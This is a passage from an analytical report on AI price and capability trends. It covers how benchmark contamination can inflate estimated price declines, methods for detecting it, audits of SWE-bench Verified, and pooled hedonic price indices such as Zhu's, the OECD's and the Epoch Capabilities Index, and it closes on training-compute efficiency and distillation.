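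The cheapest model that reaches a threshold inside this range can still cost about as much as the cheapest language model on the market. Further progress can then hardly lower the price, so the series should end on the date when the two prices met.

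## When benchmark questions reach the training data

Training on a benchmark's questions raises a model's score by more than its ability, so a weak, cheap model can look like a substitute for a stronger one. This makes the estimated price of a capability wrong even when the score threshold is well inside the benchmark's usable range.

### How test questions get in

Training sets are too large for anyone to read. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists three ways benchmark questions enter training data: web pages quote the questions, developers build synthetic exercises from them, and public datasets include a benchmark's test set.

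How much a model benefits from test material in its training data depends on the form of that material. An exact copy of a question lets the model recall the answer. A paraphrase or translation helps nearly as much and is harder to find. Exercises modelled on a test give the model practice at that type of question, even if they contain none of the test's own. A developer can also tune a model to a test's format, or to whatever its grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchleaking" for when the test's own questions enter training, and "benchmaxxing" for when a developer targets a test without them.

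Optimizing a model for a benchmark can give it real skill at that type of question, so the price of answering such questions may in fact have fallen even if the price of other work has not.

### What a memorised fifth is worth

Suppose a model's true score is 50% and it has memorised a random fifth of the questions. It gets all of those right and half of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

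A second equation from Gundlach and colleagues converts those ten points into a price difference. It relates a model's logit on GPQA Diamond to its date and the log of the cost of a run. For models on the price-and-score frontier, each additional unit of log cost is associated with 0.57 more logits. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.405 logits, which corresponds to 0.405 / 0.57, or 0.71, units of log cost. That is a twofold price difference if the log is natural and fivefold if it is base ten.

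The paper doesn't state the base, but its published coefficients settle the question. They allow a reader to work out how fast cost fell at a fixed score, which the paper also reports separately:

1. Scores rose by 1.30 logits a year when the equation ignored cost and by 0.68 when it included cost. The difference reflects more expensive models, so log cost must have risen by (1.30 − 0.68) / 0.57, or 1.09 a year.
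2. Adding cost raised the share of variation that the equation accounts for from 0.41 to 0.88, so cost accounts for 80% of what time alone left over. Dividing 0.80 by 0.57 gives 1.40, the rise in log cost for each extra logit.
3. At a fixed score, log cost therefore changed by 1.09 − 1.40 × 1.30, or −0.73 a year.

A change of −0.73 in base-ten logs is a 5.4x decline, close to the reported 5.3x, whereas natural logs would give 2.1x. The other two benchmarks also fit base ten, so memorising a fifth of the questions corresponds to about a fivefold decline. Using the 1.40 from the second step instead gives 3.7x, because fitting cost to score and fitting score to cost give different slopes when the data are scattered.

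The table applies the 0.57 coefficient to a model with a true score of 50%.

| Share of questions memorised | Measured score | Apparent price advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 1.5x |
| 10% | 55% | 2.2x |
| 20% | 60% | 5.1x |
| 35% | 67.5% | 19x |

Contamination's effect on a price trend depends on which model trained on the questions. Suppose a clean model with a true score of 60% costs $1.00 per question, and a year later the cheapest clean model at that level costs $0.10, a true decline of 10x. If a contaminated model with a true score of 50% also scores 60% on the benchmark and costs about $0.02, an analyst who included it would record a 50x decline.

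Suppose instead that the older model was the contaminated one, with a true score of 50%. A year later, a clean model of equal ability costs $0.02, but its score of 50% misses the 60% threshold. The cheapest model that qualifies costs $0.10, so the analyst records a 10x price drop, although the price of the older model's true ability fell 50x. If both models had memorised a fifth of the questions, a measured score of 60% would mean a true score of 50% for each, and the errors would cancel.

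The same error distorts an annual rate less over a longer period. A fivefold error in the total decline over two years changes the yearly decline factor by about 2.2x.

As with lucky scores, the cheapest-model rule makes inflation more likely than deflation. In an extreme case, *CoEval* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on them, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. A price study based on the public questions would have recorded the small model as a replacement for GPT-4o mini.

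Memorisation accounts for about 16 points of the 26-point gap between the small model's two scores. The fresh questions were already about 10 points harder for the model before the extra training, when it scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones.

### Detecting contamination

Developers can search their own training data for overlaps with a benchmark, as Microsoft's team did for Phi 4. The K2-Horizon team looked for shared runs of eight tokens, and most of the matches it deleted were near-exact copies. Its search has the same trouble detecting paraphrases, and it also misses translations. Outsiders can't run such a search without the training data.

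Researchers can write a parallel test, with new questions that closely match the public ones. The best-known early example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built to match GSM8K, a public set of school word problems (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Human annotators wrote the 1,205 new problems without help from a language model, and the team matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. To check the match, the team had annotators solve both sets, and in 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

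Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Small Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests partial memorisation. The contaminated models could still reason. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

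A parallel test can't detect practice on the same type of question, because such practice raises scores on old and new questions alike. Changing familiar tasks can reveal some of its effect. Qin and colleagues tested models on 89 coding tasks in their original form and in a version called MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. No model known to be uncontaminated took both versions, so part of each drop could be because the altered tasks are harder.

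Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested how well comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions detects contamination, using results from models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The comparison flagged six of the eight models trained on the original test in the standard way, and neither of the two trained only on legitimate practice questions. It missed all eight models trained on the paraphrases, because they had memorised the paraphrased wording. Newly written questions detected the contamination in those models.

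The same study shows why the comparison needs an uncontaminated model as a reference. On the HellaSwag benchmark, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased questions because paraphrasing had made the questions harder.

Another approach compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) did this with India's JEE Advanced engineering entrance exam. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points lower on the May 2025 exam than on the 2019 to 2024 exams, while open models scored about the same or slightly higher. The 2025 set has 190 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, and each drop alone is weak evidence.

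Dates can mislead. A new exam can reuse an old question, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that recent publication alone does not make a test clean. Xiao and Cheng also tried sorting models by whether they came out before or after each benchmark. For 9 of 11 benchmarks, no model in their first dataset was old enough to be clean. A larger dataset included clean models, but they were so much weaker than the rest that the comparison gave contradictory results.

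Membership tests check whether a model can reproduce something it could not have worked out. One version hides an answer option from a multiple-choice question and has the model supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed the missing option much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. Some guesses succeed because the options follow a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the model saw the question in training.

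Qin and colleagues used a stricter version on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one coding problem it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

They then recomputed the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last, while the base versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Tencent's Hy3-preview lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. The adjustment probably lowers ERNIE's score too much, because ERNIE could have solved some of the leaked questions without training on them. It also misses paraphrased questions, and a model that doesn't reproduce any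 test questions may still have trained on them. Xiao and Cheng note that later reinforcement learning can hide the traces of contamination.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how leaked answers and faulty tests can damage the same benchmark. Each task gives a model a bug report and the code from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the 500-task set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks.

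In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI told other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its auditors had examined the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report did not request.

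If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the benchmark's highest possible score was about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Leaks could therefore account for a gain of that size, though this doesn't prove that they caused the rise.

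OpenAI then tested models from three companies for signs that they had trained on the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 received each task's description, solution and tests, and questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each response revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so an analyst can't subtract the effect of recall from the scores.

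OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement because it had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could recite a complete fix. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had identified 249. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so models must be passing some of them. Some can be passed with an incomplete fix because the tests check too little. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers, but did not name a successor.

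These audits each covered one benchmark and took months of expert work. Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews cover many benchmarks, and Stewart's announcement links to them in three groups: verified, flawed and not enough information. The reviews can't show whether contamination affects a price series, because a sound benchmark may have leaked into one model's training data and not another's.

### Which models are more exposed

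Contamination inflates estimated price declines only if the cheap later models are more contaminated than the model that set the threshold. GSM1k found this pattern in 2024, when small models lost accuracy and the leading ones did not. Qin and colleagues also found it between two generations of the same model. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on one task. A commenter on the LessWrong post about training-compute efficiency, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, also expected later models to be more heavily tuned to benchmarks, but doubted that growing contamination was a big factor.

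Other evidence suggests the opposite effect or none. The drops on the Indian exam affected the leading models but not the open ones, which would make prices appear to fall more slowly than they did. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found no clear sign that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a logic test with new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 12B and Phi 4 (the model behind the 900x rate) did about as well as before, while Falcon3 10B did much worse.

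The broadest evidence comes from Xiao and Cheng, who ranked 47 public models from around 2023 and 2024 on original and then on paraphrased questions. No model moved more than three places. For 95% of the model and benchmark pairs, contamination added at most 3.5 points, about the smallest effect the method could detect. The stable rankings are reassuring for leaderboards, but a gain of a few points can still distort price estimates. On GPQA Diamond, an undeserved 3.5 points for a model scoring 50% corresponds to a price difference of about 1.8x, and an analyst looking for the cheapest qualifying model is likely to pick one that got such a boost.

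### The estimates in doubt

Four of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's 2025 price study appear, in some form, in Qin and colleagues' test of base models. The table shows the share of each benchmark that a model wrote out in full. GPQA-Main is the larger set that includes GPQA Diamond.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
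| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These models are newer than the study's data, which end in February 2025, so the table indicates which tests leak easily but provides little evidence about the models in the study. HumanEval is the riskiest, so price declines measured on it are the least trustworthy. The MATH-500 series look safest from exact copying, though developers could still have trained on similar problems.

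SWE-bench Verified results are also doubtful because the benchmark's solutions leaked into training data. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that prices fall 4.7x a year was already uncertain, and the leaks could have pushed it up or down, since expensive models as well as cheap ones reproduced the solutions.

The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond is more robust. If GPT-5.6 Luna had memorised a tenth of the questions, a measured 81.25% would mean a true score of about 79%. The 0.57 coefficient would then put the fall at equal ability at about 430-fold. Contamination can't explain the steep fall in costs on FrontierMath in 2026, because most of its problems are private. An index built from many benchmarks, such as Zhu's, depends less on any one leaked test, and Zhu's also includes a contamination audit.

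### Checking a series on held-out tasks

An analyst can check a price series by running the model that set the threshold and the cheapest later model that reached it on questions that could not have been in either model's training data. If both scores drop by the same number of points, the new questions are probably harder, and the published rate of price decline needs no correction. If the cheaper model's score drops more, the published rate is too high.

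Suppose both models score 60% on the public test, but on the new questions the older one scores 58% and the cheaper one 50%. That gap of 0.32 logits corresponds to a price difference of about 3.7x on GPQA Diamond, so a published 10x price drop shrinks to about 2.7x.

The new test has to be large. With 200 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5 points, so an 8-point gap could be due to chance. With the 1,205 questions of GSM1k, the standard error is about 2 points. With a 30-question school contest, it is about 13 points, which is too imprecise to correct a price.

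The questions also have to stay private, but even testing a commercial model on them sends them to its developer. The GSM1k team therefore kept some finished problems out of the test in case the rest leaked. Analysts should run the older model on the new questions while it is still available, because nobody can repeat the comparison after its developer withdraws it.

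## Combining many benchmarks into one price index

Leaks, saturation and lucky scores all distort a price series that depends on one benchmark. Pooling dozens of benchmarks into a single measure of capability can reduce these distortions. Economists who have done this mostly find that AI gets 1.4 to 2.4 times cheaper a year, far below the rates from threshold studies. But the result then depends on how far apart the pooled scale places the models.

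### Two kinds of index

A matched-model index compares each model's price with its price a month earlier and averages the changes. A new model doesn't affect the index until its second month on sale. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without adjusting for quality, to price software in its consumer price index.

A hedonic index uses a regression on the prices of all the models on sale:

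log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model in the same month. The month effects show how the price of a fixed capability changes over time.

Suppose the whole market consists of two models in January and three in February.

| Model | Capability | January price | February price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $4 | $4 |
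| B | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 3 | Not yet on sale | $4 |

A matched-model index shows no change, because neither A nor B changed its price. A threshold study at a capability of 2 shows the price halving, because C replaces B as the cheapest model that qualifies. A hedonic regression on the same five prices gives a fall of 17%. The arithmetic is easiest in base-2 logs, where $4 counts as 2 and $8 as 3:

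1. In January one extra unit of capability doubles the price. In February it adds nothing on average, because C costs no more than A. Over both months, the regression estimates β at 0.2 doublings per unit.
2. From January to February the average log price falls from 2.5 to 2.33, and average capability rises from 1.5 to 2.
3. The month effect therefore changes by −0.167 − 0.2 × 0.5, or −0.267 doublings, and 2^−0.267 is 0.83.

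The hedonic index shows a smaller fall than the threshold study because A and B are still on sale at their old prices, even though no careful buyer would choose B. If both were withdrawn in March, the index would fall another 31%, again without any model changing its price.

### How Zhu measures capability

Zhu's study is the largest of this kind. Its November 2026 version, which replaces the main figures of the first version, uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, recovered mostly from archived web pages, and 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Five hundred models have both a price and enough scores to estimate their capability.

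A model's score s on a benchmark, as a proportion, depends on the model's capability θ:

logit(s) = a(θ − d) + error

The parameter d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fixes the scale by setting a = 1 and d = 0 for GPQA Diamond. A model with ability θ = 0 should score 50% on it, and one with θ = 1 should score 73%. On a benchmark with a = 1 and d = 2, the model with θ = 1 should score 27%. The typical error is 0.45 logits, so a model that should score 50% will often score between 39% and 61%.

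Few models have scores on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, so Zhu connects the two groups through ten linking benchmarks. Each has at least ten scores from models released before July 1, 2024, and at least ten from later models, with the later scores still well spread out. Zhu fits these ten first and holds their a and d fixed while estimating everything else. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but it also means that any fault in a linking benchmark affects the capability estimates of all the models.

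Zhu runs the price regression on 13-month windows, keeps only the price change between the last two months of each window, and chains those changes into an index. A single regression over the whole period would assume that buyers always paid the same premium for capability, but that premium roughly halved between the first window and the last.

### What the index shows

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year (0.07 in logs), while the hedonic index fell 40% a year (0.51 in logs, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89).

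The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year. The whole hedonic decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which was worth 0.58 log points a year at the going premium for capability. Subtracting the 0.07 increase in posted prices leaves a hedonic decline of 0.51 log points a year.

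Half of the index's fall came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Starting the series in February 2025 instead of January lowers the annual rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43.

The index stops just before some of the largest price cuts of 2026. A new model can take a month to enter the data, so the index probably omits both the July 9 launch of GPT-5.6 Luna and its price cut three weeks later.

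The first version of the study included August 2026 and reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year. But August was the only month priced from live web pages rather than archived ones. Of July's 295 listings, 286 were missing in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. For the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. Zhu concluded that the August drop reflected the change of source, and overrode a rule set in advance that would have kept the month. Ending in July is safer, but it also discards any real effect of the price cuts at the end of July.

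Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability, much as threshold studies do. Among models above the median capability in January 2025, the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year in logs, or 1.6x. Above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, or 2.3x. Tracking only the cheapest models therefore does not bring the rate near 13x. The age of the thresholds may explain part of the remaining gap, because many models on sale in January 2025 already exceeded both, and prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level. Prices per token also don't reflect savings from models that use fewer tokens.

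The index also gives a listing that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one, which can change the estimated rate of decline. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, the hedonic price fell by a factor of 7 a year (1.94 in logs) without weights and by a factor of 22 (3.07 in logs) with each model weighted by its tokens. The models come from one marketplace and one year, so these rates do not carry over to the full index, but they suggest that buyers moved towards the models with the steepest gains in value.

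### The contamination audit

Each model's capability is an estimate, and the error is largest for models with few scores. When a regression uses a noisy measure of quality, it tends to understate how much buyers pay for quality, and so how fast the quality-adjusted price falls. Zhu compares three ways of handling this:

- **Plausible values**, the method chosen in advance, draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from its benchmark scores and combines the results. The draws ignore prices, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price to about 0.61 of its strength.
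- **Regression calibration** pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average capability of models that entered the market in the same month.
- **Point estimates** treat each estimated capability as exact.

Zhu does not know which is right for these data, and reports all three.

The audit then tests whether the linking benchmarks measure the same thing for old and new models. If newer models had more chances to train on a benchmark, a model's release year will help predict its score there even after accounting for its capability. Scores bunching near a benchmark's ceiling can look like the same effect, so the test includes a curved term for capability before adding the release year.

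Nine of the ten linking benchmarks had enough data for this test, and six failed: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC (an old set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI). The pattern is consistent with contamination but does not prove it, because models from different years differ in other ways. For example, reasoning models became common during the period.

Zhu dropped the six benchmarks and refitted the scale. The new ranking of 496 models was almost identical to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the price index changed much more. The table gives annual declines in logs, with 95% intervals.

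| Treatment of error | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

Removing the six benchmarks cuts the measured decline by more than half under the second and third treatments. Under the treatment chosen in advance, the cut is smaller and its interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that removing the benchmarks reduces the measured decline.

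The slower rates show how much the index depends on the six flagged benchmarks, but they can't confirm that those benchmarks leaked, because the flags come from Zhu's own test. The other four may have leaked too. Zhu's main preregistered test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication. It could cover only three of the ten linking benchmarks (WeirdML, a practice version of AIME, and METR's Time Horizon suite), and it flagged all three. The hardest MATH problems were the only benchmark that neither test flagged. The rates in the "without the six" column are therefore not more trustworthy just because they are lower.

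### Why the rate changes when the ranking does not

A hedonic index uses the distances between models' capability scores, whereas a ranking uses only their order. For example, two old models and two new ones could be scored on two capability scales.

| Model | Price | Capability on scale 1 | Capability on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and cheap | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old and expensive | $2 | 1 | 1.6 |
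| New and cheap | $1 | 2 | 2 |
| New and expensive | $2 | 3 | 3.6 |

Both scales put the models in the same order, and on both the new models are 2 units better on average. On scale 1, the price doubles with each unit of capability, so a gain of 2 units equals two doublings, and the price of a fixed capability has fallen fourfold. On scale 2, the price doubles only every 1.6 units, so the same gain equals 1.25 doublings, and the price has fallen 2.4-fold.

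Stretching the distances changes the result only if some stretch more than others, because a uniform stretch would shrink the premium per unit in proportion. In Zhu's data, dropping the six benchmarks raised the average capability gain only slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations with point estimates, but the typical premium for one standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.48 in logs. The premium fell most in the earliest window, from 1.24 to 0.27.

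A high rank correlation is therefore weak support for a price index. Xiao and Cheng find that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards, but it could still distort an index. Du (2026) relies on the same kind of check in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of token prices since 2020. Du estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about 6x a year. To test the quality scores, Du changes them by 20% and finds that models keep exactly the same order of efficiency. If every score moved by the same percentage, the order could not change, and the test would not show whether the distances between the scores are right.

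Pooling can also hide differences between kinds of task. Zhu compared the pooled capability estimates with separate estimates based on individual questions from five benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81 on GPQA Diamond but 0.10 on chess puzzles, where the comparison covered only 20 models of similar strength. A single capability number is a poor predictor of how well a model plays chess. Prices have also fallen more slowly for games than for mathematics.

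### The price per completed task

Zhu also built indices of the price per completed task, multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. In logs, one index rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48. The indices cover different months, and the interval around each estimate includes zero. In the November version of the paper, Zhu withdraws the first version's finding that this price had stopped falling, so that finding no longer counts as evidence about hard-to-grade work.

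The token counts are the index's main weakness. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each count to all the earlier months. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an older price with a newer token count. If a developer changed a model's token use after release, the index does not reflect the change.

These results neither support nor contradict Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given performance falls 13x a year. The steepest fall that any of the three intervals allows is about 4.3x a year (1.45 in logs, compared with 2.56 for 13x). But the 13x estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching a score, and Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest costs. Those 14 models account for 54 of the 578 months that models spent at the lowest cost. An index that leaves out most of the cheapest models could stay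 flat while the lowest cost fell quickly.

### The OECD's indicators

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for text, image and audio models fell about 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall to the 22 months from March 2023 to January 2025 and converts it to an annual rate of 0.88 in logs, or 2.4x. The OECD's 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80% for text models alone from January 2024 to April 2026. That fall took 27 months, so its annual rate is only about 2x.

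The OECD's method is simpler than a fitted capability scale. According to *AIKoD data*, its note on how it builds its database, the OECD measures a text model's quality as a weighted average of MMLU, GPQA, LiveBench and ratings from people's votes between chatbots, with each measure representing one kind of task. MMLU and GPQA Diamond are among the six benchmarks that Zhu's test flagged, and a leaked test has far more influence as one of four measures than as one of 64. The average also counts a point gained near a test's ceiling the same as a point gained in the middle.

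The note describes an adjustment for reasoning tokens that appears to be inverted. It multiplies the output price by the ratio of visible to total output tokens. A model that writes 1,000 visible and 9,000 reasoning tokens would have its output price multiplied by 0.1, but the buyer pays ten times the listed price for each visible token. The error may be only in the description, but if the calculation follows the wording, the index makes reasoning models look far too cheap and exaggerates the price decline since they arrived.

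### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known pooled scale. It uses the method from Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks by comparing models tested on several of them. It doesn't include prices, but economists can use its scores to measure quality in a price index.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is Zhu's equation without the error term:

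logit(expected score) = α(C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. A model slightly above the difficulty level therefore does much better on ARC-AGI, while WeirdML distinguishes models over a wider range.

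Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without choosing linking benchmarks first, and allows each benchmark its own level of noise. A model gets a rating only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that have taken only saturated or far too difficult tests. These rules handle saturation well, but they don't remove scores on leaked tests, and Epoch AI includes scores that developers reported themselves.

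Pooling benchmarks averages out the quirks of individual tests, but if most of the pooled tests are exams, it doesn't remove a model's advantage on exams in general. Phi 4, the cheap model that produced the 900x rate on GPQA Diamond, did worse in people's votes than on exams. It scores 130.1 on Epoch AI's ECI, level with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and slightly above the May 2024 GPT-4o at 128.4. The gap with GPT-4o is probably within the error, but a threshold study based on the ECI would still count Phi 4 as a replacement for GPT-4o.

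The scale's units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. A hedonic regression can use such a scale because adding 100 points to every model leaves the differences between them unchanged. Dividing price by score does not work, because the same shift would change the ratios between models.

*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), divides the price per token by the ECI score. They argue that hedonic methods suit AI poorly because progress comes in jumps, not through steady changes in a fixed set of features. Across 21 launches of leading models between March 2023 and March 2026, the price per token fell by 24.5% a year, and the price divided by the ECI score fell by 38.5% a year.

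On the published scale, GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, so dividing the scores counts a GPT-5 token as 1.19 times as good as a GPT-4 token. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50, the same data would put GPT-4 at about 26 and GPT-5 at 50, and the ratio would be 1.9. The estimated price decline would be much faster, even though the models were the same.

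The draft's figures also do not match the published scores. The gap between its two rates implies that the ECI score of leading models grew by about 23% a year, but it grew by about 8% a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At that rate, the adjusted decline would be about 30% a year instead of 38.5%.

Bontadini and colleagues leave DeepSeek-R1 out of their trend because they regard its low price as a one-time shock from a new competitor. In Zhu's index, DeepSeek-R1 accounts for about a third of the fall in February 2025. Excluding it may make sense for a trend in what the leading developers charge, but buyers could use it as soon as it appeared.

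### Testing a pooled index

A reader should first check how much of the decline comes from posted prices and how much from rising capability. If nearly all of it comes from capability, as it does in Zhu's index, the rate is only as accurate as the distances on the capability scale. The analyst should then remove the most doubtful benchmarks, refit the scale and publish the new rate, because the rank correlation between the original and refitted scales gives almost no information about the price.

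Another test is to add a constant to every capability score and recalculate the rate. If the rate changes, it depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

An analyst should also check how much the rate depends on the period. Half the decline in Zhu's index occurred in two of its 18 months, so the analyst should report the rate with the largest monthly drop removed. A per-task index also needs token counts measured every month while each model is on sale.

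## From falling prices to the compute needed for training

Cheaper chips and thinner margins lower the price of using a model without changing the computation needed to train one. Compute thresholds and many AI forecasts depend on training computation, which can rise even while prices fall.

### Why a cheaper model can take more training

Training computation depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the model, and researchers usually estimate it as

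C = 6 × N × D,

where C is in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A year later another developer reaches the same score with 25 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. The price of reaching that score fell about fourfold because the smaller model costs less to run, but training it took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the first model.

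Reasoning models show the opposite case. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training (the main training run, on large amounts of text) GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successor, o1. The analysts fitted a curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models and read off the compute at o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9x, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

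Much of that gain comes from longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes 6 points of a 34-point improvement on MATH level 5 to better performance at the same spending per question, and the other 28 to reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. The buyer pays for those chains at every use. An estimate of training-compute efficiency that includes reasoning models therefore counts some computation as saved when it has only moved from training to use.

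Rates for training and for prices can still be similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures for "algorithmic progress": Epoch AI's halving of training compute every 8 months, a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the 3x a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from prices. A small model that took a long time to train counts fully as progress in a figure derived from prices, so the similarity between the Gundlach and Epoch AI figures does not confirm either.

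### Distillation

Training a small model on a larger one's output lowers both the price of use and the apparent training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an older model, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if the compute used to train BERT is left out. If BERT took 100 units of compute, training both models took 103. Developers save compute only when they reuse the larger model. Training BERT and ten such small models would take 130 units, or 13 for each small model.

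When a small model is distilled from a larger one, analysts usually count only the small model's training compute. How large the gain appears then depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models distilled from it.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
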